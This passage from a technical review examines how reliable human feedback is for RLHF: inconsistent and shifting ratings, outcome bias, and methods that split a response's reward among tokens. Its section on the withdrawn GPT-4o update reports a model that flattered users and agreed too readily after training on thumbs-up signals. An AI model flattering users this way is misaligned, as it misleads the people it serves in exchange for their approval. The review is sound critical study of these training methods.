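Other causes could also change people's answers over three days. The questions came from the participants' own lives, and some may have learned more about the topic in the meantime. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses this problem with repeated questions. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions with up to three days between them. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Disagreement within a session is almost certainly inconsistency, so any extra disagreement between sessions is a sign of lasting change. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

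An earlier study of the same kind, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked people to compare pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six hidden repeats. The study swapped the patients' left and right positions and reordered their features to make repeats harder to recognise. People changed their answers to the controversial comparisons about 10% to 18% of the time. This is lower than the 32% for chatbot answers, but a kidney comparison lists only a few facts about each patient, while two chatbot answers can differ in dozens of ways.

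Ratings of how similar two responses are seem to change less. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated similarity on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point, whereas different annotators were within one point of each other in only 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the kind of similarity. But rating similarity doesn't require judging which response is better, and on a preference scale one point can be the difference between a slight preference and none.

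Purely random inconsistency makes training less efficient without pushing the reward model in any particular direction, and more data reduces its effect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that real inconsistency is worse, because they found that it leaned in particular directions in two RLHF datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They suggest that some annotators have no opinion on the question and answer because they were asked. But removing annotators also removes any real opinions they held, so we can't tell from the flipped verdicts whether the original or the new ones are right.

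### Standards that depend on earlier behaviour

An experiment has to keep the behaviour fixed and vary what the judge saw before it to show that a standard has shifted. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) did this with a virtual dog. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk but don't report how many. Participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they moved a slider that ran from −50, for punishment, to +50, for praise and treats.

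The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour for all three rounds, so it wasn't actually learning. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green cells, another saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the last round, all three groups saw the dog take the detour. The table shows how people rated the dog's first step in that round.

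| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | What the last round looked like | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | An improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | A decline | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised a step if the dog had been worse before and punished the same step if it hadn't. MacGlashan and colleagues call this *policy-dependent feedback*, because the rating depends on how the learner currently behaves. Ratings from the group that saw the dog improve differed significantly from those of each other group. The other two groups did not differ significantly, and the one that saw the dog decline gave the less harsh ratings of the two, whereas a simple theory of rising and falling expectations predicts the harshest. The experiment isolates the effect of earlier behaviour, provided the groups were otherwise alike. However, it compares different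 people, so it doesn't show any one person revising a rating.

The result fits the idea that people's ratings resemble an advantage, which depends on the learner's current behaviour and so changes as the learner improves. Suppose that three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 while the learner almost always picks the worst action, and about −1 once it almost always picks the best. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers deliberately reward a rough version of a trick at first and later withhold the reward. Regret can't explain the pattern, because the best available action was the same for all three groups.

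Mistaking such feedback for a fixed score can undo what the learner already knows. TAMER treats each signal as an example of the score that an action deserves. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. That was less than TAMER had learned to predict for staying still, so the reward lowered that action's score and the robot moved forward.

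Their own algorithm, COACH, uses the signal directly as an advantage, so any positive signal makes the action more likely. In a simulated grid world with ratings based on the learner's current advantage, COACH learned fastest, while 29% of TAMER's runs did not improve within 100 attempts. TAMER did slightly better when the ratings stayed fixed. The simulation shows how much an algorithm's performance depends on its assumption about feedback, but it doesn't test which assumption is true of people.

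Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for shifting standards in a larger set of human ratings. They hypothesised that people at first reward an agent for exploring but later expect it to head for the goal. They used recordings of 50 people who each watched an agent learn three games and rated it continuously for 5 to 10 minutes per game. Ji and Chen passed clips from the recordings through an image-recognition network and plotted them so that similar-looking clips lay close together. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings. They also picked out pairs of clips that looked nearly identical but came from different moments in the session, and these ratings also differed.

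This is weaker evidence than the dog experiment. Searching a room is useful the first time but not the second, so two clips that look alike can deserve different ratings even under a fixed standard. The rater may also have been inconsistent or slow to move the control. A stronger test would check whether ratings of similar-looking clips differ more when the clips are further apart in time. Inconsistency alone would produce equally large differences between clips a few seconds apart.

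Ji and Chen's remedy is to convert ratings into comparisons between clips from the same five seconds. The formula at the start shows why this should help. If clips A and B come from the same moment, the standard drops out of the difference:

$$y_A - y_B = (q_A - c + \varepsilon_A) - (q_B - c + \varepsilon_B) = q_A - q_B + \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B$$

Policies trained on these comparisons did better in all three games than policies trained to match the raw ratings when the feedback came from the 15 raters who had scored highest on cognitive tests. With all 50 raters, they did slightly worse in one game. Performance also dropped when Ji and Chen compared clips from the whole session instead of from the same five seconds, as would be expected if raters' standards shifted during the session. But clips from the same five seconds also share the same situation, which could explain the drop too.

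A change in a rater's standard cancels out of a comparison only if it raises or lowers every rating by the same amount. If a rater first values exploring and later values reaching the goal, comparisons from early and late windows favour opposite behaviour, and the reward model has to fit both. The usual method, choosing between two answers shown side by side, also removes a uniform shift but not a change in what the rater values. A thumbs-up on a single chatbot reply doesn't remove even a uniform shift, because it depends on what the user has come to expect.

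### Rating the same answer two days later

Someone who uses an answer may learn things that a paid labeler never does. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect a second rating after the person has used the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes their two-week trial with eight regular chatbot users, most of them students.

When a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini fell into one of nine topics, such as homework, shopping or travel, the BITE extension asked the user to rate it on several five-point scales. It then monitored the emails the user opened in Gmail. If an email was about the same topic as the conversation, and more than half of the distinct words in the two combined appeared in both, BITE treated this as a sign that the user might have acted on the answer. It showed them the original question and answer again, summarised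 their related activity, and asked for new ratings.

The extension captured 182 conversations, about 69% of which concerned homework. Users rated 71 of the 182 twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how many ratings rose and fell. A rise in harmfulness means the answer seemed more harmful the second time.

| Rating | Rose | Fell | Mean change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
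| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. Random inconsistency alone should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, so the pattern suggests that something else affected the ratings. If the 40 changes were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times.

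The conversations weren't independent, since they came from eight people. All 29 changes in clarity were falls, which would give a p-value far below .001 if each conversation counted separately. The reported p-value for clarity is .068, which is what the usual approximation for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives for four values that all fall. The reported .083 is what it gives for three equal rises. The researchers therefore probably tested one average per person. If so, the trust result rests on at most eight data points, and half of the participants may account for all the falls in clarity.

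They also tested five kinds of rating. If none had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one had a p-value below .05. A standard correction for five tests would require a p-value below .01, which the result for trust doesn't meet. All five averages did become less favourable, but a person in a more critical mood is likely to lower several ratings at once, so the five declines are probably not independent evidence.

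Even if the fall in trust is real, BITE can't show what caused it. The participants' own accounts include several of the four causes:

- One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence. A colleague then pointed out that the policy had been repealed. The later judgement is better here, because the answer had been wrong from the start.
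- Another cooked from a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and was disappointed by the meal. (BITE had not collected ratings of this conversation.) The confusing instructions are a fault in the answer, while the disappointing meal could also be due to the cook.
- A third read several papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot. They then raised their rating of its relevance from "very" to "extremely", so checking an answer doesn't always lower its rating.
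- The participant with the recipe also said that the repeated surveys had made them notice how readily chatbots agree with people. That is a shift in standard, and the study itself brought it about.

The last account points to the main weakness of the design. BITE showed people their old conversation and asked them to reconsider it, which may make someone more critical even if nothing has happened since. The trial had no control group that rated the same conversations again after the same delay without a related email, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the passage of time and the request itself. The email was also only a rough sign of an event, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues say it doesn't establish that the user had acted on the answer. People could ignore the prompts, and they may have been more likely to respond when an answer had caused trouble.

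Repeated contact can also raise ratings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Ratings of the model's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session, whether or not the model had personal information about the user. Participants rated a new conversation each day rather than re-rating an old one, so the study doesn't contradict BITE. But it shows that simply taking part in a study for several days can shift people's ratings, and in the opposite direction to the one BITE found.

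Asking people why they changed their rating is a poor substitute for a control group. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose the better of two AI responses. In 200 trials, the researchers secretly swapped the responses afterwards, so that people appeared to have chosen the one they had rejected. Participants detected only 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Some justified the choice they hadn't made, while others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice. If people can explain a preference they never expressed, their explanation of why a rating fell may be wrong too. The account of the workplace policy is more convincing than most because the participant confirmed the repeal with another source.

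BITE therefore shows that developers can collect later ratings during everyday use, and that these eight people's ratings tended to fall. Researchers could find out why by running a larger trial and asking for second ratings at random times as well as after relevant events. Independently checking whether each answer was correct would also help, because users should then lower their ratings of wrong answers much more than those of right ones.

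### Judging a decision by its result

Someone who knows how a decision turned out has more information for judging it, but may use that information badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of decisions made under uncertainty. In one, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and lengthen his life expectancy by five years, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. The students rated the doctor's decision more highly if told that the patient had survived than if told that he had died.

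The students knew everything that the doctor had known. The doctor couldn't tell which patients would be among the 8%, so the patient's death was no reason to think less of the decision. Students who were asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, yet outcomes still affected their ratings. This is *outcome bias*. It differs from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that a result was more predictable than it was.

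Baron and Hershey found the same effect with gambles. Students even thought better of a choice when the option the person had turned down also did badly. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people. Each participant saw only successes or only failures, whereas students in the original had rated both versions of a case, which may have alerted them to the comparison. The gap in ratings was about 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for an effect of this kind, and it also appeared among people who said outcomes should not count.

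These experiments isolate the effect of knowing the outcome by varying only the outcome and keeping the decision and the information behind it the same. They concern doctors and gamblers, but the bias could easily carry over to ratings of chatbots. If a chatbot recommends a reliable laptop and the buyer happens to get a faulty one, the advice was still good. A buyer who lowers their rating after the laptop breaks makes it less accurate.

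In other cases the result does reveal something about the advice. Suppose a user can't tell whether a chatbot's coding advice is good, in which case it works 90% of the time, or poor, in which case it works half the time. If both are equally likely at first, a failure lowers the probability that the advice is good from 50% to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

and a success raises it to about 64%. Lowering the rating after a failure is then the correct response. It would be a mistake only if the user had already known how good the advice was, as Baron and Hershey's students knew the risks of the operation. The less a judge can tell from the answer itself, the more they should learn from the result.

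Outcome bias also matters less when developers average many judgements. If thousands of people follow the same advice, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the average reflects how often the advice works. The average can still mislead if people punish failures much more severely than they reward successes, because a risk worth taking may then get a low score. Luck doesn't cancel out in a single comparison, so a user who prefers an agent's run because it happened to succeed may be rewarding a reckless step and penalising a careful one.

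A drop in ratings after people see an outcome, such as the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 in a shopping study, does not by itself show that the first ratings were wrong. It is good evidence of this if the outcome exposes a false statement, such as a claim that a product has a feature it lacks. Whatever the outcome, later judgements also rely on memory unless people see the original conversation again, and people may remember little more than its most intense moment and its end.

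### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Companies also have reason to suspect that immediate approval is a poor guide. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

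A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

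This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it describes several changes that it made at once. The posts don't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the rest. They also contain no data on individuals who rated a reply and later changed their minds, so they aren't evidence that people revise their ratings. At least three other explanations fit the same events:

- The people who complained may not have been the people who had pressed thumbs-up.
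- Users may have gone on liking the flattery, while OpenAI and outside critics judged it to be harmful.
- Each agreeable reply may have deserved its rating when taken alone, while the harm came from hundreds of them together.

The third explanation does not require a change of opinion. A user can stand by every thumbs-up and still dislike the chatbot that those ratings produce, because nobody asked them to rate the overall pattern. Asking the same users to rate the same replies again a few weeks later would detect a change of opinion but miss this problem. Users would have to judge the whole series of conversations to reveal it.

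## Training experiments that divide one score among the tokens of a response

Developers can collect one human judgment per response and divide the resulting score among the response's tokens. Several research groups have done this using the reward model's scores for unfinished text, the reward model's attention, the trained policy's probabilities, or the effect of removing parts of the response. Human comparisons of complete responses are consistent with many different splits, so each method must add an assumption that doesn't come from the human data. Training experiments can show whether a model does better with a particular split, but rarely whether the split is correct.

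### Scoring unfinished text

RED, the method that Li and colleagues propose, scores the response again after every token and credits the token with the change:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Here $R(x, y_{\le t})$ is the reward model's score for the prompt and the first $t$ tokens. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.7 when an answer opens with "Yes", that token gets +0.6. Li and colleagues get these scores from the existing reward model, without training a new network. The model already computes an internal state at every token, and its final layer, which normally converts only the last state into a score, can convert all of them in the same pass.

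The token rewards add up to $R(x,y) - R(x,\varnothing)$, the score of the response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so subtracting it doesn't change which response is best. RED is therefore potential-based shaping with the prefix score as the potential. Since shaping doesn't change the true advantages, RED can help only by reducing noise or by giving early tokens a signal before the value function has learned to provide one.

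Ordinary PPO can already include part of RED's method. Ouyang and colleagues started their value function as a copy of the reward model, so the change in its score across a token initially equals RED's reward for that token. PPO then trains the copy to predict the results the policy gets, whereas RED keeps using the original prefix scores.

### Dividing the score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the split from the reward model's attention. When the last layer computes the state that produces the score, it gives each token a share of its attention. Chan and colleagues average these shares over the layer's attention heads and rescale them so that the shares $\alpha_t$ of the response's tokens add up to 1. The reward for token $t$ is

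$$\hat r_t = b\,\alpha_t R(x,y) + (1-b)\, r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary terminal reward and $b$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score the method spreads out. The reward model computes the attention anyway, so the method adds little cost.

Chan and colleagues argue that this too is potential-based shaping, with the potential equal to the attention shares so far multiplied by the final score. But a potential may depend only on the text so far, and both the final score and the attention shares depend on what the model writes next. Their proof works if each unfinished text has only one possible continuation, as when the model always picks its most probable token. During RLHF the model samples its tokens, so the continuation varies. The best policy still doesn't change, because the token rewards of every complete response add up to its original score.

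PPO normally credits a token only with rewards from that point onward, because a token can't affect rewards that came before it. But attention-based rewards are shares of the whole response's score, so a later token can change the rewards for earlier ones. Suppose three sentences have attention shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a bad third sentence lowers the score of the whole response from 6 to 2. The reward at the third sentence falls from 1.2 to 0.4, a loss of 0.8. The other 3.2 points come off the rewards for the first two sentences, so PPO doesn't count them against the third sentence, which caused the loss.

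The doubts about attention in the robot experiments apply here too, because a token's share can't be negative and a large share doesn't show that the token caused the score. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings, including dialogue.

### The token rewards implied by DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, and its standard derivation treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive it again with each token as an action. They begin from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Write $s$ for the text so far, $a$ for the next token and $s'$ for the text after adding it. The best policy under this goal satisfies

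$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

The value $V(s)$ already subtracts the penalty for the tokens to come. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The left-hand side is the reward that DPO implies for a token. With $\beta = 0.1$, this reward is about +0.07 for a token whose probability has doubled and about −0.07 for one whose probability has halved. The middle expression is an advantage, with the KL penalty included in the value. The right-hand side is the original reward, shaped with $V$ as the potential.

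Adding up the token rewards cancels all the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. That last value is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, and the result is DPO's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}\right)$$

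In theory, if the totals of all possible responses were known, they would determine a single set of implied token rewards. Every way of dividing the same totals leads to the same best policy, and therefore to the same probability ratios.

Real training data contain only a few responses to each prompt. For each pair, DPO's gradient pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, all by the same amount. Tokens end up with different rewards only because the network generalises. If a phrase is equally common in preferred and rejected responses, the pushes on it roughly cancel, while a phrase that appears mainly in rejected responses becomes less probable.

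Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO performs some type of credit assignment. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats this and adds that DPO can direct reward to key tokens "to some extent", but it relies on Rafailov and colleagues for the evidence. Rafailov and colleagues also show that every language model, even a badly trained one, is optimal for some token reward, so the formula alone isn't evidence that DPO assigns credit correctly.

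### Adding the model's own token scores

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, add a second source of information to DPO. They give a language model two instructions, one to rewrite a response so that it is better and one to make it worse. They don't need the rewritten text. Instead, they compare how probable each token of the original response is under the two instructions:

$$\hat r_t = \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{eval}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{better}}, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{eval}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{worse}}, y_{<t})}\right) - 0.5$$

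The score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A token that is twice as probable under the "better" instruction scores +0.17, and one that is half as probable scores −0.17. T-REG then adds a term to DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, w \sum_t \beta\, \hat r_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum covers the tokens of both responses, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term. The weight $w$ is large when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, and it scales the extra term just as it scales DPO's own gradient.

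This gives a good token in a rejected response some protection. DPO pushes the token down with strength $\beta w$, and the extra term pushes it up with strength $\alpha\beta w\hat r_t$. The net push is therefore proportional to

$$\alpha \hat r_t - 1$$

Since $\hat r_t$ is at most 0.5, the token's net push can be upward only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. With a smaller $\alpha$, T-REG still discourages a good token, but less than a bad one.

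Zhou and colleagues tested T-REG on Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it, both from 2024. T-REG beat DPO by up to 3.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 4.4 on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model scores responses to instructions. T-REG doesn't strictly divide the human score, because its token scores needn't add up to a total set by that score. They contain a language model's assessment of the response. The improvement could come from that assessment as well as from a better division of the human score.

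### Removing parts of a response

RED measures what a token adds when the response grows from left to right. The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, measures what a part adds on average over all the orders in which the parts could arrive. For a response with a set $N$ of $n$ parts,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

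where $v(S)$ is the score of a response that contains only the parts in $S$. Suppose that two sentences are worthless alone but earn 6 points together. RED gives the first sentence 0 and the second 6, while the Shapley value gives each of them 3.

*SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among the parts of a response. An exact calculation requires scoring every subset of the parts, which means 1,024 scores for ten parts and more than a million for twenty. In practice, long responses therefore require either large parts or an approximation.

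Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that tokens are too small a unit. They say that people judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and that a single noisy verdict can't support a separate score for each token. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

To estimate a sentence's influence, S2T-RLHF deletes one word from it and scores the altered response, using up to three different words. It summarises the effects in a vector $v_i$, which relates changes in the meaning of sentence $i$, as the language model represents it, to changes in the score. The method then looks for positive numbers $b_i$ that satisfy

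$$u_i = \sum_j \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, b_j = \frac{1}{b_i}$$

and gives each sentence a share of the score in proportion to $u_i$. The condition comes from Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a joint gain. It is easiest to understand when the vectors are perpendicular, meaning that the sentences affect the score in unrelated ways. Then $u_i$ is simply the length of $v_i$, so a sentence's share depends on how strongly it affects the score and not on whether it raises or lowers it.

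Within a sentence, a small network gives each token a positive share of the score. The network and the policy are trained together on the same loss, which has no term that measures whether a token contributed. As Chen and colleagues write the loss, the network can reduce it for a good response just by moving weight to tokens to which the policy already gave a high probability.

### One response under two methods

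One of Li and colleagues' RED-trained models correctly named Leopold I as the first king of Belgium, then claimed that he had led the Allied forces in the 1815 campaign. A shortened version of that answer has two true sentences followed by a false one: "The first king was Leopold I. He came to the throne in 1831. He led the Allies at Waterloo."

Suppose the reward model scores the prompt alone at 1, and the text at 3, 4 and 2 after the first, second and third sentences. RED's token rewards then add up to +2, +1 and −2 for the three sentences. In S2T-RLHF, if the sentences' influence vectors are perpendicular and have lengths of 2, 1 and 2, the sentences get 40%, 20% and 40% of the score.

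To train the policy, S2T-RLHF uses these shares to adjust a single advantage for the whole response:

$$A_t = A^{\text{seq}}\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right], \qquad A^{\text{seq}} = R(x,y) - \text{baseline}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the sentence's share multiplied by the token's share within the sentence, $\bar w$ is the average weight, and clipping limits extreme values. The strength of the adjustment is $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in generalised advantage estimation. The table's values hold if $\lambda$ is 1, clipping has no effect, all tokens within a sentence get equal shares, and the three sentences are equally long.

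| | Names Leopold I | Gives the year 1831 | Puts him in charge at Waterloo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the text so far | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| RED: total reward of the sentence's tokens | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| S2T-RLHF: sentence's share of the score | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| S2T-RLHF: advantage per token, baseline of 1 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| S2T-RLHF: advantage per token, baseline of 3 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

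With a baseline of 1, the response is better than expected, and training encourages the false claim as strongly as the correct name. With a baseline of 3, the response is worse than expected, and training discourages both equally. The term in square brackets is never negative, so the shares change the size of each token's update but not its direction. Lowering $\lambda$ only makes the updates more equal in size.

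RED can encourage the first sentence and discourage the third, provided the prefix score falls at the false claim. Its rewards equal the advantages only when the value function predicts zero everywhere and each token gets credit only for its own reward. If the value function is exact, RED and a terminal reward give the same advantages. Standard PPO with a good value function can therefore also treat the two sentences differently in this way, which S2T-RLHF's formula can't do.

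Chen and colleagues write that RLHF is unstable partly because the updates to all tokens in a response have the same sign. Their method makes the updates differ in size, but they still all have the same sign.

A true sentence in a poor response will also appear in better ones, so with equal weights the errors in scoring it cancel on average over many samples. They may not cancel if the weights are unequal. Suppose a good ending follows the first sentence half the time, giving an advantage of +1, and a bad ending follows it the other half, giving −1. The average update is zero if the first sentence always has the same weight. If its weight is 0.6 with the good ending and 1.2 with the bad one, the average is −0.3, and training makes the model less likely to write a harmless sentence.

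### What the training runs found

Li and colleagues tested RED on three tasks. For question answering they used Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt (according to their appendix, though their main text calls the rankings human). They fine-tuned each base model on the top-ranked responses, then trained it with PPO, with or without a split reward. The table gives the average score from the reward model used in training, and how often GPT-4 judged the PPO-trained model better or worse than the fine-tuned model it started from.

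| Base model | Reward | Reward-model score | Better than the start | Worse than the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | At the end | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | Split by attention | −0.43 | 28.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | Split by RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | At the end | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Split by attention | 2.48 | 28.0% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Split by RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
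| Qwen2.5-7B | At the end | 4.16 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Split by RED | 4.50 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

RED had the highest reward-model score each time, but training maximises that score, so it isn't an independent test. GPT-4 judged the improvement to be large only for LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. With the other two models, both from 2024, RED won more often but also lost more often. The gap between wins and losses rose from 12.5 to 13 points for LLaMA3-8B and fell from 6.5 to 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all three base models are far weaker than current ones.

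RED did better in direct comparisons with PPO. On Nectar, GPT-4 preferred RED by 33% to 19.5% with LLaMA-7B and by 41% to 29% with LLaMA3-8B. On summarising Reddit posts, where people had provided the comparisons, the margins were 51.5% to 43.5% and 51.5% to 46%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons per test. If so, chance could explain both summarising results.

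People also favoured RED. Li and colleagues gave 20 participants ten questions per dataset and asked them to pick the best of three responses. On Nectar, participants picked RED's response 42% of the time and PPO's 23.5%. But if everyone answered the same ten questions, this result depends on only ten prompts.

On a third task, which combined a helpfulness score with a harmfulness score, RED usually improved both. But with RLOO, an algorithm without a value function, it raised the average helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 while the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%. Splitting a score can make training more effective at raising it, including at the expense of other goals.

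Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, using S2T-RLHF, standard RLHF, attention-based credit and SCAR for the same number of training steps each. They then compared the results on five datasets using a larger reward model from the same family as the one used in training. S2T-RLHF won more often than it lost against standard RLHF on all five datasets, against SCAR on four and against attention-based credit on three. Some margins were tiny, such as 47.7% to 47.5% against SCAR on one dataset of toxic prompts.

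They repeated the comparison with two other pairs of policy and reward model, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred S2T-RLHF and how often it preferred the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy | Against standard RLHF | Against attention-based credit | Against SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% to 28.4% | 50.9% to 31.8% | 45.6% to 35.3% |
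| Qwen3-4B | 56.8% to 29.8% | 50.9% to 31.5% | 46.3% to 35.6% |

These results are more consistent than RED's, though the policies are small. The methods also ran for the same number of steps, even though some take much longer per step. In the main set-up, a step took 11.7 seconds with standard RLHF, 13.2 with attention-based credit, 21.2 with S2T-RLHF and 27.0 with SCAR. Standard RLHF could have trained for about 80% more steps in the time that S2T-RLHF needed.

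### Whether better credit explains the gains

A model can improve after its developers split the reward among the tokens, even if the split is wrong. The new rewards may make training less noisy, change the effective size of the updates or happen to suit the chosen training settings better.

Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that correct credit explains only part of S2T-RLHF's gain. The method beat standard RLHF by 53.3% to 38.3% with its bargaining step, and by 51.4% to 38.8% when every sentence received an equal share instead. Most of the margin therefore remained without any estimate of which sentences mattered. Training the token network in advance also did not make learning more stable. Chen and colleagues write in an appendix that the benefit "does not stem from more precise token-level allocation" and call the method a form of regularisation, meaning a constraint that keeps training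 from reacting too strongly to noise. Elsewhere in the paper, they also credit the specific ways of dividing the score.

The evidence that S2T-RLHF makes training more stable is mixed. Early in training, the PPO objective changed between checkpoints by an average of 0.0010 with S2T-RLHF and 0.0113 with standard RLHF, but the reported spreads, 0.013 and 0.034, were both larger than the difference between these averages. Late in training, the model trained with S2T-RLHF had drifted further from the reference model than the one trained with standard RLHF, with a KL divergence of 0.0084 compared with 0.0052.

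In one illustrative set of runs with about three times the usual learning rate, attention-based credit and SCAR became unstable and their rewards fell below zero, while S2T-RLHF remained stable. Chen and colleagues attribute the instability to noise amplified by fine-grained credit. S2T-RLHF also clips its token weights and mixes them with equal weights, so the runs don't show whether its use of sentences or these safeguards kept it stable.

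Li and colleagues tested whether RED's split has to be accurate. They added random noise to each token's reward, as large as the normal spread of rewards within the response, and adjusted the last token to keep the total the same. RED still did better than a terminal reward. They take this as evidence that even an imperfect split helps. The result doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant, because random noise averages out over many responses. Shuffling RED's rewards among the tokens of each response would be a sharper test, because it would keep the total and the spread but break the link between each token and its reward.

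Another of their tests shows that the results are sensitive to details unrelated to token credit. RED's total leaves out the score of the prompt alone. When Li and colleagues added it back, spread evenly over the tokens, the test score for LLaMA-7B fell from 3.48 to 2.77, compared with 1.46 for a terminal reward. About a third of RED's gain over the terminal reward therefore disappeared, even though the total added back depends only on the prompt and does not indicate which tokens are good. The scores on the training prompts barely differed, at 3.35 and 3.34, so chance variation between runs may also have contributed.

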